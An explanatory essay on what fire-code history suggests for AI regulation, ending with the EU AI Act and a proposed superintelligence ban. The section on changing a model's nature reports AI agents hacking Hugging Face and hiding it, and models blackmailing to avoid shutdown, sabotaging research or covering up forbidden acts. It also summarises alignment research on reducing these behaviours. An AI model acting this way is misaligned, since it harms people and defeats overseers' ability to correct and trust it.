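# Fire safety codes and what they teach about governing AI

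## How fire codes are made and enforced

A fire code is a body of law about how people must keep and use buildings, so that fires start less often and kill fewer people when they do. In the United States, private organisations write most of the text, states and cities turn it into law, and local officials enforce it with permits, inspections, fines and closures. Insurers paid for much of the early work. Some people who want rules for artificial intelligence (AI) now look to this system as a model because it copes with a hazard (something that can cause harm) that nobody can make harmless. Fire codes instead reduce the risk, which is how likely the hazard is to cause harm, and how much, under given conditions.

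### How a fire grows in a room

Fire needs fuel, oxygen, heat and an uninterrupted chemical reaction among them. Outdoors, much of the heat escapes, but indoors the hot gases collect under the ceiling and radiate heat down onto the furniture. The furniture then gives off flammable vapour, which burns and heats the gases further. Once the gases pass about 600 °C, every exposed surface in the room can catch fire at nearly the same moment, which fire scientists call flashover. According to *Fire Dynamics*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the floor at that point receives about twenty times the heat of a sunny day.

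*Fire Dynamics* (Madrzykowski, 2012), a NIST engineer's lecture to the fire service, puts the heat output needed for flashover in an ordinary room with an open doorway at about 2,000 kilowatts. One burning sofa peaks at roughly twice that. NIST and the Chicago Fire Department also lit a sofa in a furnished townhouse with the outside doors and windows shut. Flames reached the living-room ceiling within two minutes. After three and a half minutes, smoke had come down to the floor in all the open areas and the fire was dying down for lack of oxygen. Then the team opened the front door, and about half a minute later a firefighter broke the living-room window. The room flashed over within a minute of the window breaking.

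People inside a burning building have a few minutes to escape, and opening the wrong door can shorten that time. Much of any fire code aims to give them more time or to get everyone out before it runs out.

### Burnt cities, laboratories and exits

American cities in the nineteenth century were built quickly and largely of timber, and owners relied on insurance to cover fire losses. The economic historian Dalit Baranoff has described how badly that worked. A fire in New York's business district in 1835 bankrupted 23 of the city's 26 local fire insurers, and the survivors responded by spreading their policies over many towns. This was not enough, because competition kept premiums too low to cover more than the losses of ordinary years. The Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted 68 of the roughly 200 companies doing business there, and policyholders recovered about 40 percent of what the insurers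 owed them. Another 32 companies failed after Boston burned a year later.

Insurers first tried to fix prices, and in 1866 seventy-five companies founded the National Board of Fire Underwriters to set uniform rates. Members gave up by 1870, tried again after the Chicago and Boston fires, and failed again. In 1877 the Board left rates to local agents and turned to collecting statistics and promoting fire prevention. It drafted a model building law in 1891 and a fuller model building code in 1905. A model code is a set of rules that a private body writes for governments to adopt as law. Many municipalities adopted the 1905 code, whole or with changes (Crawford and Goh 2025, *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management*).

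Historians disagree about how much credit the insurers deserve. Crawford and Goh present them as leaders of reform from the 1870s on. The sociologist Marc Schneiberg, interviewed in *Conflagration in Baltimore* (Rhodes, 2015), thinks many executives did not mind high losses so long as they could raise premiums to match. Maynard Metcalf, a zoologist at Johns Hopkins, complained in 1916 that insurance had taken away the owner's reason to build safely. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the trade body campaigned for better buildings while its member companies generally charged careful and careless owners much the same.

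The Baltimore fire of February 1904, which destroyed more than 1,500 buildings on 86 city blocks, and the San Francisco fire two years later pushed insurers towards prevention. This time they paid about 90 percent of the claims in both cities, but their rate rises afterwards met fierce political resistance, and prevention began to look cheaper. The National Board sent engineers into 55 large cities. Within eighteen months of the first report, 43 cities had spent a total of $5 million on their fire defences, many of them hoping for lower premiums as well as fewer fires.

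Private organizations write much of the fire code. One of them, Underwriters Laboratories, traces back to the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, where insurers worried about the miles of electric wire hired a young engineer, William Henry Merrill, to inspect it. In 1894 he opened a testing laboratory with $350 of equipment, and he signed his first report on March 24 (Brady, *129 Years*, 2023). The organization published its first safety standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903.

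The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) formed in 1896 around an effort by insurance executives and others to agree on one standard for automatic sprinklers. Sprinklers had proved effective in textile mills, but by the NFPA's own account, installers within 100 miles of Boston were following nine different standards. A fire in Baltimore later showed why common standards matter, when firemen who had come forty miles by rail from Washington found that their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. NIST's *History* records that staff of the federal standards agency then surveyed hose threads across the country, and that in 1905 the NFPA adopted a standard coupling based on their figures.

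These early rules protected property. The 1896 sprinkler standard aimed to reduce property loss, according to the International Code Council's *General Concepts and History*, and the forms on which NFPA members reported fires had no question about deaths. That changed after a run of disasters, the best known of which was the 1911 fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York, which killed 146 workers. In June 1913 the NFPA created a Committee on Safety to Life. The committee's first report, from 1914, reprinted in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 90* (2012), listed seven fires, including Triangle, that had killed over 1,000 people in total. It concluded that the exits had been inadequate in all seven, whatever the building was made of. The committee had also reviewed the law. Several states told it that they had no real legislation on exits, and some cities left the matter to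 the fire department's discretion.

Eight years later the committee had a code for schools. Schulte (2013), in *Fire Protection History-Part 180*, gives the text, which shows the shift away from protecting property: "Property damage from fire is not the concern of this code." The committee aimed to have the building empty three minutes after the alarm, and worked out what stairs that required. It assumed that 45 people a minute could pass down each 22 inches of stair width, and that fire or smoke would block the largest staircase. A school with 450 pupils on its upper floors therefore needed three staircases 44 inches wide, so that two could carry the children if the third was blocked. Frances Perkins, who had witnessed the Triangle fire and later became US Secretary of Labor, was a member of the committee. The committee's work on exits grew into what is now the NFPA's Life Safety Code.

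American fire departments reported over 750,000 home fires in 1980 and just over 350,000 in 2023. Crawford and Goh credit much of the decline to codes, materials and standards. These probably helped, but the totals alone are not enough to separate the effect of a wiring rule from that of fewer people smoking in bed.

### One rule, from committee to fine

The building code sets how many exits a building needs, where they go and how wide they are, while the fire code requires that they stay clear. Headwaters Economics' *Fire Code*, part of a planning guide for places exposed to wildfire, makes the same distinction between a building code, which governs design and construction, and a fire code, which governs prevention for as long as the building stands.

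The distinction between construction rules and rules on operation and maintenance matters most for old buildings. Construction rules apply mainly to new work, so an old hotel may lawfully keep a staircase that is too narrow for a new building. This is called grandfathering. Rules on operation and maintenance apply to existing conditions as well as new ones, according to Building Code Solutions' *2024 IFC Overview and Update* (2026), a set of training slides for code officials, so the hotel may not store mattresses on that staircase.

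The rule about clear exits starts in a model code written by a private body, and at that stage it binds nobody. Two model fire codes compete in the United States, the NFPA's Fire Code and the International Fire Code. The International Code Council, an association that also produces the country's main building code, publishes the second. Committees draft and agree on the wording, and the Council revises its codes every three years.

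A model fire code becomes law when a government adopts it, usually through incorporation by reference. As the International Code Council explains, the adopting law names the title and edition of the model code and sets out in full only the local changes. Texas law lets each city do this for itself. Irving, near Dallas, adopted the 2024 edition of the International Fire Code in 2026, after posting the draft on its website at least 21 days before the council acted. The City of Irving's *Ordinance No. 2026-11254* (2026) amends the model text in dozens of places, sometimes making it stricter. For example, a building counts as a high-rise in Irving if it has an occupied floor more than 55 feet above the level where fire engines stand, compared with 75 feet in the model code.

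Because each government chooses which edition to adopt and when, Americans live under many versions of the same code. The International Code Council's *Master I-Code Adoption Chart* (2026) shows that in April 2026 New York based its building code on the 2024 edition and Indiana still used the 2012 one, while in Missouri only certain agencies and localities had adopted any edition. Adoption of the electrical code is also uneven. In the mid-2010s the NFPA found that nearly a third of states had skipped at least one update in ten years, and that many had removed safety requirements.

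The authority having jurisdiction, an office or official, enforces the adopted code by approving and inspecting buildings. The authority is usually the fire marshal, but sometimes a building official or even a private consultant. In Irving it is the head of the fire department's prevention division, whom the ordinance calls the fire code official. Builders need permits for particular installations, from fire alarms to electric-vehicle chargers. Nobody may use a building until the fire code official has reviewed the application and approved the building, and the city has then issued a certificate of occupancy. An owner may propose a material or method that the code does not mention, and the official may accept it after finding it at least equal to what the code prescribes in strength, fire resistance, durability and other qualities.

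Inspectors return once the building is in use. If one finds a chain on an exit door, the official can issue a notice or order to remove it. An owner who ignores the order faces, on conviction, a fine of up to $2,000. Each day is a separate offence, so chaining a door for a month could cost $60,000. Closure is a heavier sanction. When the city closes a facility for breaking the law, officials must revoke its certificate of occupancy, and the owner can get a new one only by meeting all current codes, or the strictest version of them that the officials think practicable. An old building can lose its grandfathered status this way, which gives its owner a reason to fix the door even if the fine alone might not.

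Owners can appeal. Six of the seven members of Irving's appeals board come from the building trades and professions, including an electrician, a plumber and a home builder, and the seventh is an "interested citizen". Cities have to recruit people who understand sprinklers from among those who sell and install them.

### Britain and Switzerland

Britain relies less on private model codes. In England, the national Building Regulations state what a building must achieve, for instance that people can escape from it, and government guidance called Approved Document B describes accepted ways of achieving it. The local council or a registered private firm checks the building work. Once people move in, a separate law applies, the Fire Safety Order of 2005. It requires a "responsible person", normally the employer or whoever controls the premises, to carry out a fire risk assessment and act on it.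 The local fire service can inspect, serve notices and prosecute. After a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017, Parliament passed the Building Safety Act 2022, under which a national Building Safety Regulator oversees the construction and management of tall residential buildings, broadly those of at least 18 metres or seven storeys. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own rules.

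In Switzerland, the association of cantonal fire insurers still writes the fire protection regulations, and the 26 cantons have made them binding nationwide through an agreement among themselves. In 19 cantons, a public insurer has a monopoly and covers every building. It is often involved in fire prevention too, so the body that pays for fire damage also has a say in preventing fires. The other cantons leave buildings insurance to private companies, and enforcement varies. In Valais, one of these cantons, the municipalities carry out the inspections. A bar fire in Crans-Montana, which is in Valais, killed dozens of people on January 1, 2026.

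### The same questions for AI

In 2023, Brady, who runs the research arm of what was Merrill's laboratory, worried that breakthroughs in AI and other fields could be as disruptive, and perhaps as dangerous, as the recent technologies that have contributed to cyberattacks and climate-driven disasters. Comparing AI with fire requires defining a few terms. An AI model is the trained network, and one model can draft letters, check contracts and write software. An AI deployment is a model put to a particular use, with its tools, permissions, safeguards and users. The same model poses different risks when it answers questions about library hours than when it helps a hospital decide which patients to see first. An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions, such as sending email or changing files, as well as answering questions. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Frontier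 developers are the companies that train the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

A fire inspector in Irving can walk into a building, see a chain on a door and order the owner to remove it. Someone inspecting an AI deployment would need a rule to apply, a government that had adopted it, and observable evidence of whether the operator was following it. Which of the mechanisms developed for fire safety (privately written codes, local adoption, product testing, inspection, insurance) could provide those things for AI?

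## What it means that a hazard's nature cannot be changed

An inspector who finds a can of petrol under a hostel staircase cannot make the petrol less flammable, but can make the guests safer by ordering the owner to move it. In the terms used by safety standards, moving the can reduces the risk but does not change the hazard. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", where harm means injury to people or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity.

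The probability depends partly on exposure. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a reference work on natural and man-made disasters, uses the word for people, housing and other assets in places where the hazard could strike. Thirty guests asleep above the petrol are exposed to it, but nobody would be if the can stood in an empty field. The probability also depends on whether something, such as a nearby heater, sets the petrol alight, and on whether the guests could then get out. The owner can change any of these without changing the petrol, or can get rid of the petrol, which eliminates the hazard.

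With these terms, the argument for regulating AI in the way that codes regulate fire runs as follows:

1. Nobody can change how fire behaves.
2. Safety from fire must therefore come from the conditions around it.
3. AI is like fire in this respect.
4. Governments should therefore regulate how people deploy AI, and not what AI models are.

If this conclusion is right, a regulator should deal mainly with the hospital that uses a model to sort patients, or the firm that gives an AI agent access to its bank account, and should place few requirements on the company that trained the model.

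No law will change the temperature at which a room flashes over. But fire is a reaction among fuel, oxygen and heat, so these are part of the hazard itself rather than conditions around it. People choose most of the fuel and often the source of heat, and some of the best-known fire safety measures changed those ingredients, with mixed results.

### Changing the cigarette, the walls and the sofa

Cigarettes that set fire to bedding, clothes or furniture are among the main causes of fatal fires. According to *Impact of reduced ignition propensity cigarette regulation on consumer smoking behavior*, lawmakers had been trying since 1974 to require cigarettes designed to go out when nobody is smoking them. New York brought in the first such law in 2004, Canada followed in 2005, and every US state had one by 2011. The maker uses paper with bands that let through less air, so the burning tip tends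 to die when it reaches a band unless the smoker draws on it. To pass the test, at least three quarters of the cigarettes that a laboratory lights and lays on filter paper must go out before they burn their full length.

It is unclear how many lives fire-safe cigarettes have saved. Yau and Marshall (2014), in *Association between fire-safe cigarette legislation and residential fire deaths*, linked state laws requiring them to a 19 percent fall in deaths from home fires. Butry and Thomas (2017), in *Cigarette Fires Involving Upholstered Furniture in Residences*, estimated that in 2011 the new cigarettes cut such fires by 45 percent and the deaths from them by 23 percent.

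Fire deaths were already falling when states began to require fire-safe cigarettes. Bonander, Jakobsson and Nilson (2017), in *Are fire safe cigarettes actually fire safe?*, tried to separate the effect of the laws from that decline. Because states had passed their laws in different years, the researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. After allowing for the national trend, they found no significant effect on fire deaths overall or on the number of fires that cigarettes caused. Deaths from cigarette fires seemed to fall in some versions of the analysis, but the effect disappeared when the researchers allowed for each state's own trend or compared cigarette fires with fires from other causes. It would also be odd for a cigarette designed to prevent ignition to reduce deaths without reducing fires.

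The data are poor, since 41 percent of the fires in the national database had no recorded cause. Bonander and colleagues also reviewed laboratory tests on real upholstery, which found little difference between the new cigarettes and the old ones. A modest benefit is still possible, because the strictest version of the analysis would miss an effect that built up slowly. When the European Commission argued for a similar rule, it expected a reduction of up to 40 percent, which looks much too high.

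Whatever their effect, these laws regulate the design of cigarettes and place no requirements on smokers. If that design counts as one of the "conditions around" a fire, then the phrase covers nearly everything except the chemistry of burning.

Non-combustible construction goes further than preventing sparks, because it removes fuel. The Roots of Progress' *No silver bullet*, an essay on what the history of fire suggests for AI, compares preventing sparks to lining up dominoes and trying to make sure nobody ever tips the first one. Building in brick, stone and concrete removes some of the dominoes. It helped end the fires that destroyed whole city districts, but it did little about the contents of rooms. A burning sofa gives off as much heat in a concrete room as in a wooden one, and one sofa can be enough to cause flashover.

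California tried to change the sofa itself with a 1972 law requiring all upholstered furniture sold in the state to be fire retardant. In 1975 the state issued a test, Technical Bulletin 117, which required the foam inside to withstand a small open flame for 12 seconds. Manufacturers could choose how to pass, and most added flame-retardant chemicals to the foam. Because making one product for the whole country was simpler, people across the United States bought sofas built to California's rule.

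The main chemical until 2004 was a mixture called PentaBDE. The United States and Canada used about 46,000 metric tons of it between 1970 and 2004, mostly in furniture, according to *Hand-Me-Down Hazard*. PentaBDE does not bind to the foam, so it escapes into household air and dust. *A Comparison of PBDE Serum Concentrations in Mexican and Mexican-American Children* reports that Californian house dust contained 7 to 10 times as much of its components as dust from elsewhere in the United States and Canada. These compounds last a long time and build up in the body. *Why is it So Difficult to Choose Safer Alternatives for Hazardous Chemicals?* lists laboratory and animal studies that link them to cancer, hormone disruption and harm to the developing brain, and reports that Americans' body levels are up to ten times those of Europeans.

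All this might have been justified if the foam had protected people, but when California's regulator proposed a new test in 2013, it concluded that the foam had not. The chemical industry argued that the foam slowed fires and gave people more time to escape. The California Department of Consumer Affairs' *Initial Statement of Reasons* explained that in a real fire the cover fabric catches first and exposes the foam to a much larger flame than the one in the test. Federal researchers had found no significant difference between treated and untreated foam, and treated foam could even make smouldering worse. The regulator estimated that furniture fires killed about 50 Californians a year and that smoking materials caused 44 of those deaths, so the existing rule's main test, which used an open flame, addressed the wrong source of ignition.

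The replacements did not end the trouble. Volz (2025), in *A Proposal to Permanently Ban Flame Retardant Chemicals*, describes how makers moved from PentaBDE to organophosphate esters, another family of retardants. Tests by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had shown that a fire-resistant layer between fabric and foam slowed the flames, with or without chemicals in the foam. Some of those layers contained fibreglass, and California has banned layers containing it from January 2027 because people might inhale the fragments. Volz fears that makers will go back to chemicals. CPSC staff have also criticised the 2013 test, which uses a smouldering cigarette. *The Feasibility, Benefits and Costs of Adopting TB 117-2013* (2016) records their view that it does not deal effectively with smouldering fires, because small tests like this have not reliably predicted how real furniture burns.

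The international guide for standards writers tells them to check that a measure against one risk does not create another intolerable one. California's rule failed that check for nearly forty years. That failure is a reason to be careful when altering a hazardous product, but hardly a reason to leave every such product alone, since the fire-resistant layers did work.

### Removing the hazard instead of guarding it

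Trevor Kletz, who spent 38 years at the British chemical company ICI, built an approach to safety on the question of whether a hazard needs to be there. In 1974 an explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough in England. According to Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, Kletz noticed that the plant's process was so inefficient that it had to hold a large stock of hazardous chemicals. If the process had converted more of its raw material, the plant would have held less, and there would have been less to explode. In 1977 Kletz gave a lecture on the idea titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak".

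The idea is now called inherent safety, and Kletz developed it into four principles. Designers should use smaller amounts of a hazardous material, or replace it with a less hazardous one. If they must use it, they should use it in a less hazardous form or under milder conditions, such as lower temperature or pressure. They should also limit the effects of a failure through the design itself, without relying on added protective equipment that may break or that staff may neglect. In 1984, a toxic release from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 2,000 people. The operator, Union Carbide, had been storing large amounts of an intermediate chemical, and it greatly reduced its stocks afterwards.

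ISO/IEC similarly ranks inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. It uses this order because even well-designed guards fail or people get round them, and users do not always follow instructions.

While Kletz was ICI's safety adviser, the company's rate of fatal accidents fell from seven per 100 million working hours in 1968 to 2.5 in 1982, and almost none of the later deaths came from chemical processes. But Kletz did not publish the idea of inherent safety until 1978. He had spent the previous decade circulating accident reports and persuading plant managers to change their habits, so inherent safety probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

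Inherent safety also has a limit that matters for AI. Sometimes the property that makes a material dangerous also makes it useful, as process safety engineer Dennis Hendershot pointed out in an introduction to inherent safety for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012). Petrol is useful as a fuel because it burns, so a refinery can keep less of it on site and use simpler equipment, but it cannot remove the flammability. Kletz accepted this and said he was not proposing to ban plants with large hazardous stocks. He wanted designers to make low stocks one of their aims, because in the past they had accepted whatever the process called for.

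Anyone who deploys an AI model can follow that advice without changing the model. An assistant that answers questions about a library's opening hours doesn't need permission to send email or run programs, and without those permissions it can't be tricked into misusing them. Whether the company that trained the model can also remove the dangerous part from the model itself depends on how closely AI resembles fire.

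### Can developers change what a model is?

The best argument that an AI model's hazards cannot be changed is that, as with petrol, the same property makes it useful and dangerous. A model that can find a security flaw for a program's owner to fix can also find it for a thief to exploit. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged in messages to one another that they were breaking their instructions. Companies want the same hacking skill to defend their own systems. If a developer removed it from a model, the defenders would lose it as well.

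Even here the comparison with petrol is not exact. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method for confining knowledge with both good and bad uses to particular modules of a language model, which the developer can then switch on or off. A developer could in principle give the full model to vetted security researchers and a reduced one to everybody else, whereas a refinery cannot make petrol that is flammable only for certain buyers.

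Those agents were also dangerous because of what they tended to do with their hacking skill, and training does change that tendency. Anthropic had found earlier that models from several companies sometimes did harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to train such behaviour out of Claude, the company's model. They used three similar tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22 percent of the time on average.

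The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a very similar temptation and did not give in. The rate fell only to 15 percent. They then improved the transcripts so that the AI also discussed the ethics of what it was doing, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. Giving reasons in the examples seems to have mattered more than showing the right action.

The result most relevant to the fire argument came from a different set of examples, in which a person had the ethical problem and the AI only gave advice. These conversations looked little like the tests, where the AI itself had to act, but a small set of them lowered the rate to about 1 percent, as did a set of near copies of the test 28 times as large. The advice examples also improved the model's score on a broader automated audit, while the near copies did not. In separate experiments, training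 models on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent. In a smaller model, the gains from such documents lasted through later training by reward.

Training a model on near copies of a test has the same weakness as California's treated foam, which passed the 12-second flame test without making the chair much safer. Kutasov and colleagues say such training can make matters worse, because the test then misses the problem. They also warn that their tests cover a limited set of situations, and that a later model's score of zero does not guarantee that the problem is gone.

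OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives more reason for doubt. It reports experiments with a similar method, in which researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs partway through its development. Documents about misbehaving AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning. On more realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference. The two companies used different models and documents, so both results may well be right. Together they suggest that success depends on details that nobody yet understands well.

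Seven months after its encouraging results, Anthropic was still investigating why its models misbehave. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company increasingly needs its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, to understand misbehaviour, catch it during training and deployment, and anticipate how training will shape later models. One worry is that newer models can solve more of a problem without writing out the steps, so people who read only the output may miss more. Lindsey adds that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do.

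The comparison between AI and fire fails here because developers choose how a model behaves to a considerable degree, as a manufacturer chooses the paper in a cigarette, whereas nobody chooses how combustion behaves. Developers cannot yet show that a change made in training will hold in every deployment. That is a good reason to regulate deployments, where limits on permissions still help if the training fails. It is no reason to exempt training, because a developer can correct a fault there once for every deployment that uses the model, instead of each deployment needing its own guard.

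### Not building it

A third view is that neither training nor controls on use will be enough for the most dangerous systems, and that nobody should build them. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to that effect, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. In his announcement, Sanders cited the attack on Hugging Face.

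*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would count an AI system as superintelligence if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so, according to a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar. A system would also qualify if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system, and would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. People who tried to evade the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

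The bill's sponsors assume that developers can change the nature of any AI model short of superintelligence. The new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from advanced models, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command, and would order destruction only for superintelligence.

Fire offers only a partial precedent for a ban. Medieval towns made people cover their fires at night, but they could not do without fire, and people gave up open flames for light and heat only when electricity offered something better. PentaBDE is a closer precedent. American makers voluntarily stopped producing it in 2004, the European Union banned it the same year, and the Stockholm Convention, an international treaty, banned it in 2009. Governments decided that nobody should make the substance, however carefully a factory might handle it. The reasoning resembles Kletz's, although he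 addressed designers and did not discuss bans.

One objection to banning superintelligence is that it is hard to define. PentaBDE has a known composition, and a chemist can find it in a cushion decades later. The first part of the bill's definition depends on how broad a "broad range" of tasks is, and the strongest models of late 2026 already match people on many tasks. A developer might not know until after training whether it had built something illegal. Supporters can answer that the new agency would settle the details, as agencies do under other vague laws, and that the pause would give it time. But existing models would be legal or illegal under that wording on the day the law took effect, so the agency could not put off deciding which ones it covered.

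The other objection is that a ban in one country would not stop developers in another. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence anywhere in the world. The record with PentaBDE is discouraging, since the United States signed the Stockholm Convention but never ratified it. Europe still benefited from its own ban, because most of the harm from a treated sofa stays in the house. But if superintelligence is as dangerous as the bill's sponsors believe, a country that refused to build it would still be exposed to one built abroad.

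## Sorting buildings and AI systems by use

Most AI systems fall outside any ban that lawmakers have proposed, so regulators still have to decide how strict to be with each one. Regulators face the same decision with buildings, and fire codes base it mainly on what people do there. A building's use puts it in an occupancy class, which determines how tall it may be, which materials the builder may use, and what exits, alarms and sprinklers it needs.

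### Who is inside and what can burn

The International Building Code sorts buildings into ten classes by use. The National Fire Sprinkler Association's *Occupancy Classifications in the International Building Code* lists them as assembly, business, educational, factory and industrial, high hazard, institutional (which includes hospitals and prisons), mercantile (shops), residential, storage, and utility and miscellaneous.

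The classes differ largely because their occupants differ in how easily they can get out. Office workers are awake, know the stairs and have plenty of space. Hotel guests may be asleep, and most have never seen the back staircase. A theatre audience is awake, but hundreds of strangers sit close together in the dark and tend to head for the door they came in by. Patients on an operating table cannot leave. A warehouse may hold only three people, all of whom know the way out, but it may also contain enough fuel to burn for days.

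The NFPA's codes set numerical thresholds for some of these differences. According to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor, a gathering place counts as assembly once it holds 50 people, and a building counts as health care when it treats four or more people who cannot save themselves. In an article for ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, the NFPA explains that a dentist's office or urgent care clinic is an ordinary business if no more than three patients at a time would need help to escape, for example because they are sedated, and falls into a stricter class if there are four or more.

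The same test applies to people who are physically fit. North Collier Fire's *Occupancy Classifications* (2024), the policy of a Florida fire district, puts prisons in their own class because the occupants are behind locks they do not control. A training chart from the International Code Council arranges care facilities by whether residents can get out unaided, from halfway houses, where all can, through assisted living, where some cannot, to nursing homes and hospitals, where many cannot. The cutoff of four patients is arbitrary, but an inspector can easily check it.

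High hazard is the exception because it depends on a building's contents rather than its occupants. Shums Coda Associates (2024) explains in training slides for code officials that a building enters this class when it holds more of a dangerous material than the code allows in one control area, a part of the building that fire barriers separate from the rest. A hardware shop with a shelf of paint thinner is therefore still classed as a shop, but it would become a high-hazard building if the owner kept enough thinner in the back to exceed the limit.

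### One room, five crowds

Within a class, much depends on the occupant load, the number of people for whom a space must be designed. Designers usually work it out by dividing the floor area by a figure for each kind of use. Consider a room with 2,100 square feet of clear floor. Washington State's building code, as published by the Washington State Legislature, gives these results:

| Use of the room | Square feet per person | Occupant load |
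|---|---|---|
| Storage | 300 | 7 |
| Exhibition gallery | 30 | 70 |
| Tables and chairs | 15 | 140 |
| Chairs only | 7 | 300 |
| Standing crowd | 5 | 420 |

iDigHardware's *Occupant Load Estimator*, an online calculator, takes its figures from the 2024 edition of the International Building Code, which is also the model for Washington's table.

The rules for the same room change from one row to the next. As a gallery, the room already exceeds the 50-person threshold for assembly. As a standing venue, it needs exits for three times as many people as it does with seating at tables.

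A restaurant owner can raise a room's capacity from 140 people to 420 in ten minutes, without a builder, by stacking the tables against the wall. The International Building Code therefore requires a room used for different purposes at different times to meet the rules for all of them. A restaurant that holds dances must be built for dancing as well as dining. The permitted number of people is then posted on the wall, where a fire marshal can compare it with the crowd.

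### Mixed uses and changes of use

A hotel may also contain a restaurant, some shops and a car park. Under the International Building Code, its designers can put fire-rated walls and floors between the uses and apply each class's rules to its own part. They can instead leave out the barriers and apply the strictest of the rules on height, area and fire protection to the whole building. High-hazard areas always need the barriers.

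When an owner puts a building to a new use, its class has to change too. The National Fire Sprinkler Association's *Turning a Home into a Medical or Custodial Facility* (2025) sets out the steps for converting a family house into a care home. Two of the main questions are how many people will live there and whether they can get out by themselves. Even if the bedrooms stay the same, eight frail residents need more protection than a couple with two teenagers did.

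The official then checks the building against the rules for its new class. An old building can lose some of its grandfathered exemptions, so its owner has a reason not to report the change.

### The Ghost Ship warehouse

The building at 1315 31st Avenue in Oakland, California, was officially a warehouse. The Los Angeles Times' *Before deadly Oakland fire, Ghost Ship warehouse was scene of legal sparring* (2016) reported that the owner had no permit to use it as a residence. But the leaseholder had sublet space to artists, and one resident said that 25 people lived there. On December 2, 2016, a fire broke out below a music event on the upper floor and killed 36 people.

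According to the Oakland Fire Department's *Origin and Cause Report* (2017), the building was a block from the nearest fire station and had no sprinklers or automatic fire detection. Neither of its two staircases led outside, so anyone who came down arrived on the burning ground floor, among passages walled with pianos and salvaged timber. The front staircase was partly made of pallets, and furniture upstairs hid the way to the other one. A man who had been staying there for two weeks escaped by hanging from a kitchen window and dropping to the ground. He told investigators that people who did not know the building would not have known the windows were there, because of the objects in front of them.

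Some of this would have mattered less in a real warehouse, where a few workers know every door, but it was deadly for a crowd of visitors at night.

According to Bisnow's *Illegal Uses At Ghost Ship Were Apparent From The Beginning*, the lease made clear that the tenant planned an artists' collective, which the zoning did not allow. The city could have granted a permit for one, but nobody applied. Although the lease also prohibited living there, the tenant rented out living spaces. The broadcaster KQED reported that applying for a fire department permit would have automatically notified the inspectors.

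Neighbours complained about rubbish and illegal building work. A city inspector came on November 17, about two weeks before the fire, but left when no one answered the door. Inspectors needed the owner's permission or a court order to enter.

The code had classes for homes and for places of assembly, with strict rules for both. But the building would have moved into those classes only if someone had applied or an inspector had got inside. The people who could have applied would then have had to pay for sprinklers and proper stairs, or move out.

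### How the European Union sorts AI systems

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also sorts mainly by use. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and, since December 2, 2026, apps that make fake nude images of real people. The second level covers high-risk uses. At the third level, providers mainly have to disclose the use of AI, for example by telling people that they are talking to a machine. The fourth level covers all other systems, which the Act places under no specific duties.

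An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can be a product that already needs independent safety checks, or a safety component of one, such as AI in a surgical robot. Its use can also appear in Annex III of the Act, a list that includes sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan.

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, sets out considerable duties for high-risk systems. The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it.

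None of these duties applies yet. The Act's general start date was August 2, 2026, and authorities began enforcing the transparency rules that day, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law passed in July, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons include delays in technical standards and in national governments' preparations.

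The amended Act also grandfathers existing systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A building can keep this kind of exemption for a century, but AI products change so often that few are likely to keep it for long, unless providers and regulators disagree about what "significant" means.

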